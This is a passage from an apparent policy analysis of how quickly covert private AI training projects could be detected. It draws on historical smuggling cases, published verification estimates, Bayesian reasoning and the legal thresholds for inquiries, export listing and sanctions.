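| Supermicro servers | Not public | US officials | Up to 10 months for the spring 2025 shipments | Three people charged, none tried |
| Megaspeed | Concerns raised by official monitoring | US Commerce Department | About a year | Nvidia stopped supplies; investigation continues |
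| $160 million chip network | Not public | US investigators | Up to 14 months | Charges; at least one guilty plea |
| Chip purchases by Chinese universities | Procurement records | C4ADS | Up to 14 months | Public report |
| Brooklyn electronics dealers | Not public | US investigators | Up to 20 months | Three guilty pleas |
| Wartime fission research | Missing journal articles | Georgy Flyorov | About 2 years | Encouraged a Soviet bomb programme |
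| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies | Entry in a trial registry | The journalist Antonio Regalado | 29 months | Work stopped after the births; prison |
| Khan's sales to Libya | Intelligence reports | British intelligence | About 3 years | Parts seized; Libya disarmed |
| Khan's sales to Iran | Intelligence reports | US agencies | About 12 years, until they agreed on his role | Exposed after Iran had the technology |

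The clinics and tankers operated largely in the open. The median lag for the other ten cases, all of which were eventually discovered, is about 17 months. It doesn't reflect activities that stayed hidden.

The example project would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and only Preventive's exposure clearly took less time than that. But the project would first spend perhaps 20 months on construction. Seven of the ten lags are shorter than the 29 months it would need to finish, counted from the start of construction.

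The smuggling cases suggest a less reassuring comparison, because their lags began when goods started to move. If all the chips arrived just before training, investigators would have nine and a half months from delivery, so a lag of 10 to 14 months would be too long. If deliveries took a year, as they would at the pace alleged in the Supermicro case, investigators would have about 21 months from the first delivery, and the same lag would leave them seven to 11 months to act.

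### Published judgements of how detectable a project is

Most published estimates concern governments trying to cheat on a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, partly because public data leave many chips unaccounted for.

The treaty Koopmanschap and Barten describe would track every new chip, so inspectors would only have to find chips already hidden when it began. No such treaty exists, and a private group could keep buying chips each year. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't consider legal and commercial obstacles or what should follow a detection. For a private project in a welcoming country, these issues could matter more than the limits of satellites.

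*Covert AI Projects*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to *AI 2040*, takes a different approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips if they cooperated. Most of those chips are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. The summary says a covert project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

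According to a passage from the supplement quoted in an online discussion, if China began a year before the agreement, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which does not account for the chance of later detection.

These percentages are less reassuring when applied to a private group. If the world has about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, 1.5% is 780,000, enough for nearly eight of the example projects. The decade-long delay also depends on an agreement limiting research everywhere, and no such agreement exists today. However, a private group would lack the Chinese state's ability to requisition chips and control officials.

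In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing is in large, declarable data centres, but they were summarising an interview about the same plan, so their figure is not independent.

One critic in an online discussion put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%. He assumed that the United States and China feared AI enough to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, and that both would search hard for covert projects and might bomb any they found. He also doubted that anyone other than those two countries could hide 100,000 chips. Someone replied that each government would still be tempted to cheat, because a more powerful AI would give it a geopolitical advantage.

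The 70% is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and the reasons for it apply only partly to a private project in 2026. Intelligence agencies have less reason to search when no treaty exists, though a company has weaker defences against them than a state does. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on secrecy inside AI companies, mentions the objection that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, would probably discover a secret effort. However, a service that found the project might prefer to copy the model and tell nobody.

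*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more optimistic about methods a government could build in advance. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features in chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, although the technical layers need much more research.

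Only some of these methods would help with a private project that has declared nothing. Inspectors cannot attach monitors to chips they have not found or interview employees whose names they do not know. That leaves whistleblowers, intelligence services and any security features the chip maker has already installed. Whistleblower reports and human intelligence may come from the same few employees, so they may be less independent than they appear.

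### Why a clean search is not proof

Proving that something does not exist is a familiar problem in arms control. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

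Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden project exists, then runs a search with a 75% chance of finding it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a project exists falls to 20%. If careful owners would hide a project well enough to lower the search's chance of finding it to 58%, the chance that one exists falls only to about 30%. A government would still have to decide whether a 30% chance was low enough.

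Daley considers a possible agreement between the United States and China in which each side would reveal sensitive information to reassure the other. More inspections would give more assurance but also more opportunities for espionage. A private group cannot offer access in return, and a government that wanted to inspect it would have to ask the host country. The host might refuse because inspectors could also see the secrets of other tenants or of its own agencies. A search could also harm lawful companies, since each false alarm could expose their designs or customers.

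### What evidence would justify a response

An authority can match the strength of its response to the probability. It should act if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to an innocent company, which means that

probability > harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right).

If questioning an innocent company does 1% as much harm as questioning a hidden project does good, questioning is worthwhile when the probability of a hidden project is above about 1%. If mistakenly cutting off a company's chips does a quarter as much harm as correctly doing so does good, the threshold is 20%. If the harm and good are equal, as they might be for sanctions, the threshold is 50%. These ratios are invented too, but they show why an inquiry needs far less evidence than a penalty.

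| Response | Who could order it | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about owners and use | Host regulators; a supplier or bank dealing with its own customer | Two or more independent signs |
| Inspection of the site | The host government; a supplier with a contractual right of access | Several signs, or an unexplained refusal to answer |
| Suspension of chips, support or cloud service | The supplier or provider; the US Commerce Department for items under its rules | Documents that contradict the company's account, or a false answer |
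| Asset freeze and other sanctions | The US Treasury under a presidential order; EU governments acting unanimously | Direct evidence about named people or companies, confirmed by an independent source |
| Seizure or prosecution | Courts and police with jurisdiction | Proof of a specific offence |

An inquiry can start from warning signs alone. The Commerce Department's guidance to chip sellers includes both warning signs and due-diligence steps, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025), so a seller that sees those signs should investigate before it ships. Suppliers may be the first to question a project that bought its chips lawfully.

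The company's reply would also be evidence. Suppose 80% of hidden projects but only 10% of lawful companies would refuse to answer or give a false answer. Either response would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, raising the 11% probability from the earlier example to 50%. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation rules can treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation. No equivalent rule applies to a private AI company abroad, and a company might have lawful reasons to refuse, such as a contract with a tenant, so the questions have to come from someone entitled to an answer.

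Cutting off a company's supplies does not require proof of a crime. A supplier can choose to stop selling, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. A committee of US government departments can also put a company on the Entity List of restricted buyers if the committee has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers would then need a licence to send the company chips, replacement parts or other items covered by US export rules. Listing might be the strongest measure available against a project that had broken no law.

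Commerce can also restrict exports to specific addresses. Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* describes licence requirements on all shipments of Commerce-controlled items to 18 addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey, which the department linked to a high risk of diversion. Commerce introduced the measure against Russia in 2024 and later extended it to trade with Iran. Such a rule is useful against a network that keeps changing company names, and against a large data centre, which cannot easily move.

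A cloud provider could act faster by ending a contract. The government has narrower power to require this, because the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 would not cover a private group without restricted owners unless the department added the group to a list.

Sanctions would take longer and need a stronger public case. The US Treasury can freeze assets only under a programme based on a president's declaration of a national emergency, and no known programme is aimed at private AI training. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, and anyone sanctioned can challenge the evidence in the EU's courts. If the best evidence came from a spy, governments might have to choose between protecting the source and justifying the decision. American and British officials faced this choice with A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network until they seized cargo from the ship *BBC China*.

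These foreign measures would not switch off chips that were already running, but the host government could do so by entering the site or ordering the power company to disconnect it. If the government refused, other governments could offer help with the lost investment, threaten to restrict the country's own access to chips, or publish their evidence, as the United States threatened to do with Pakistan.
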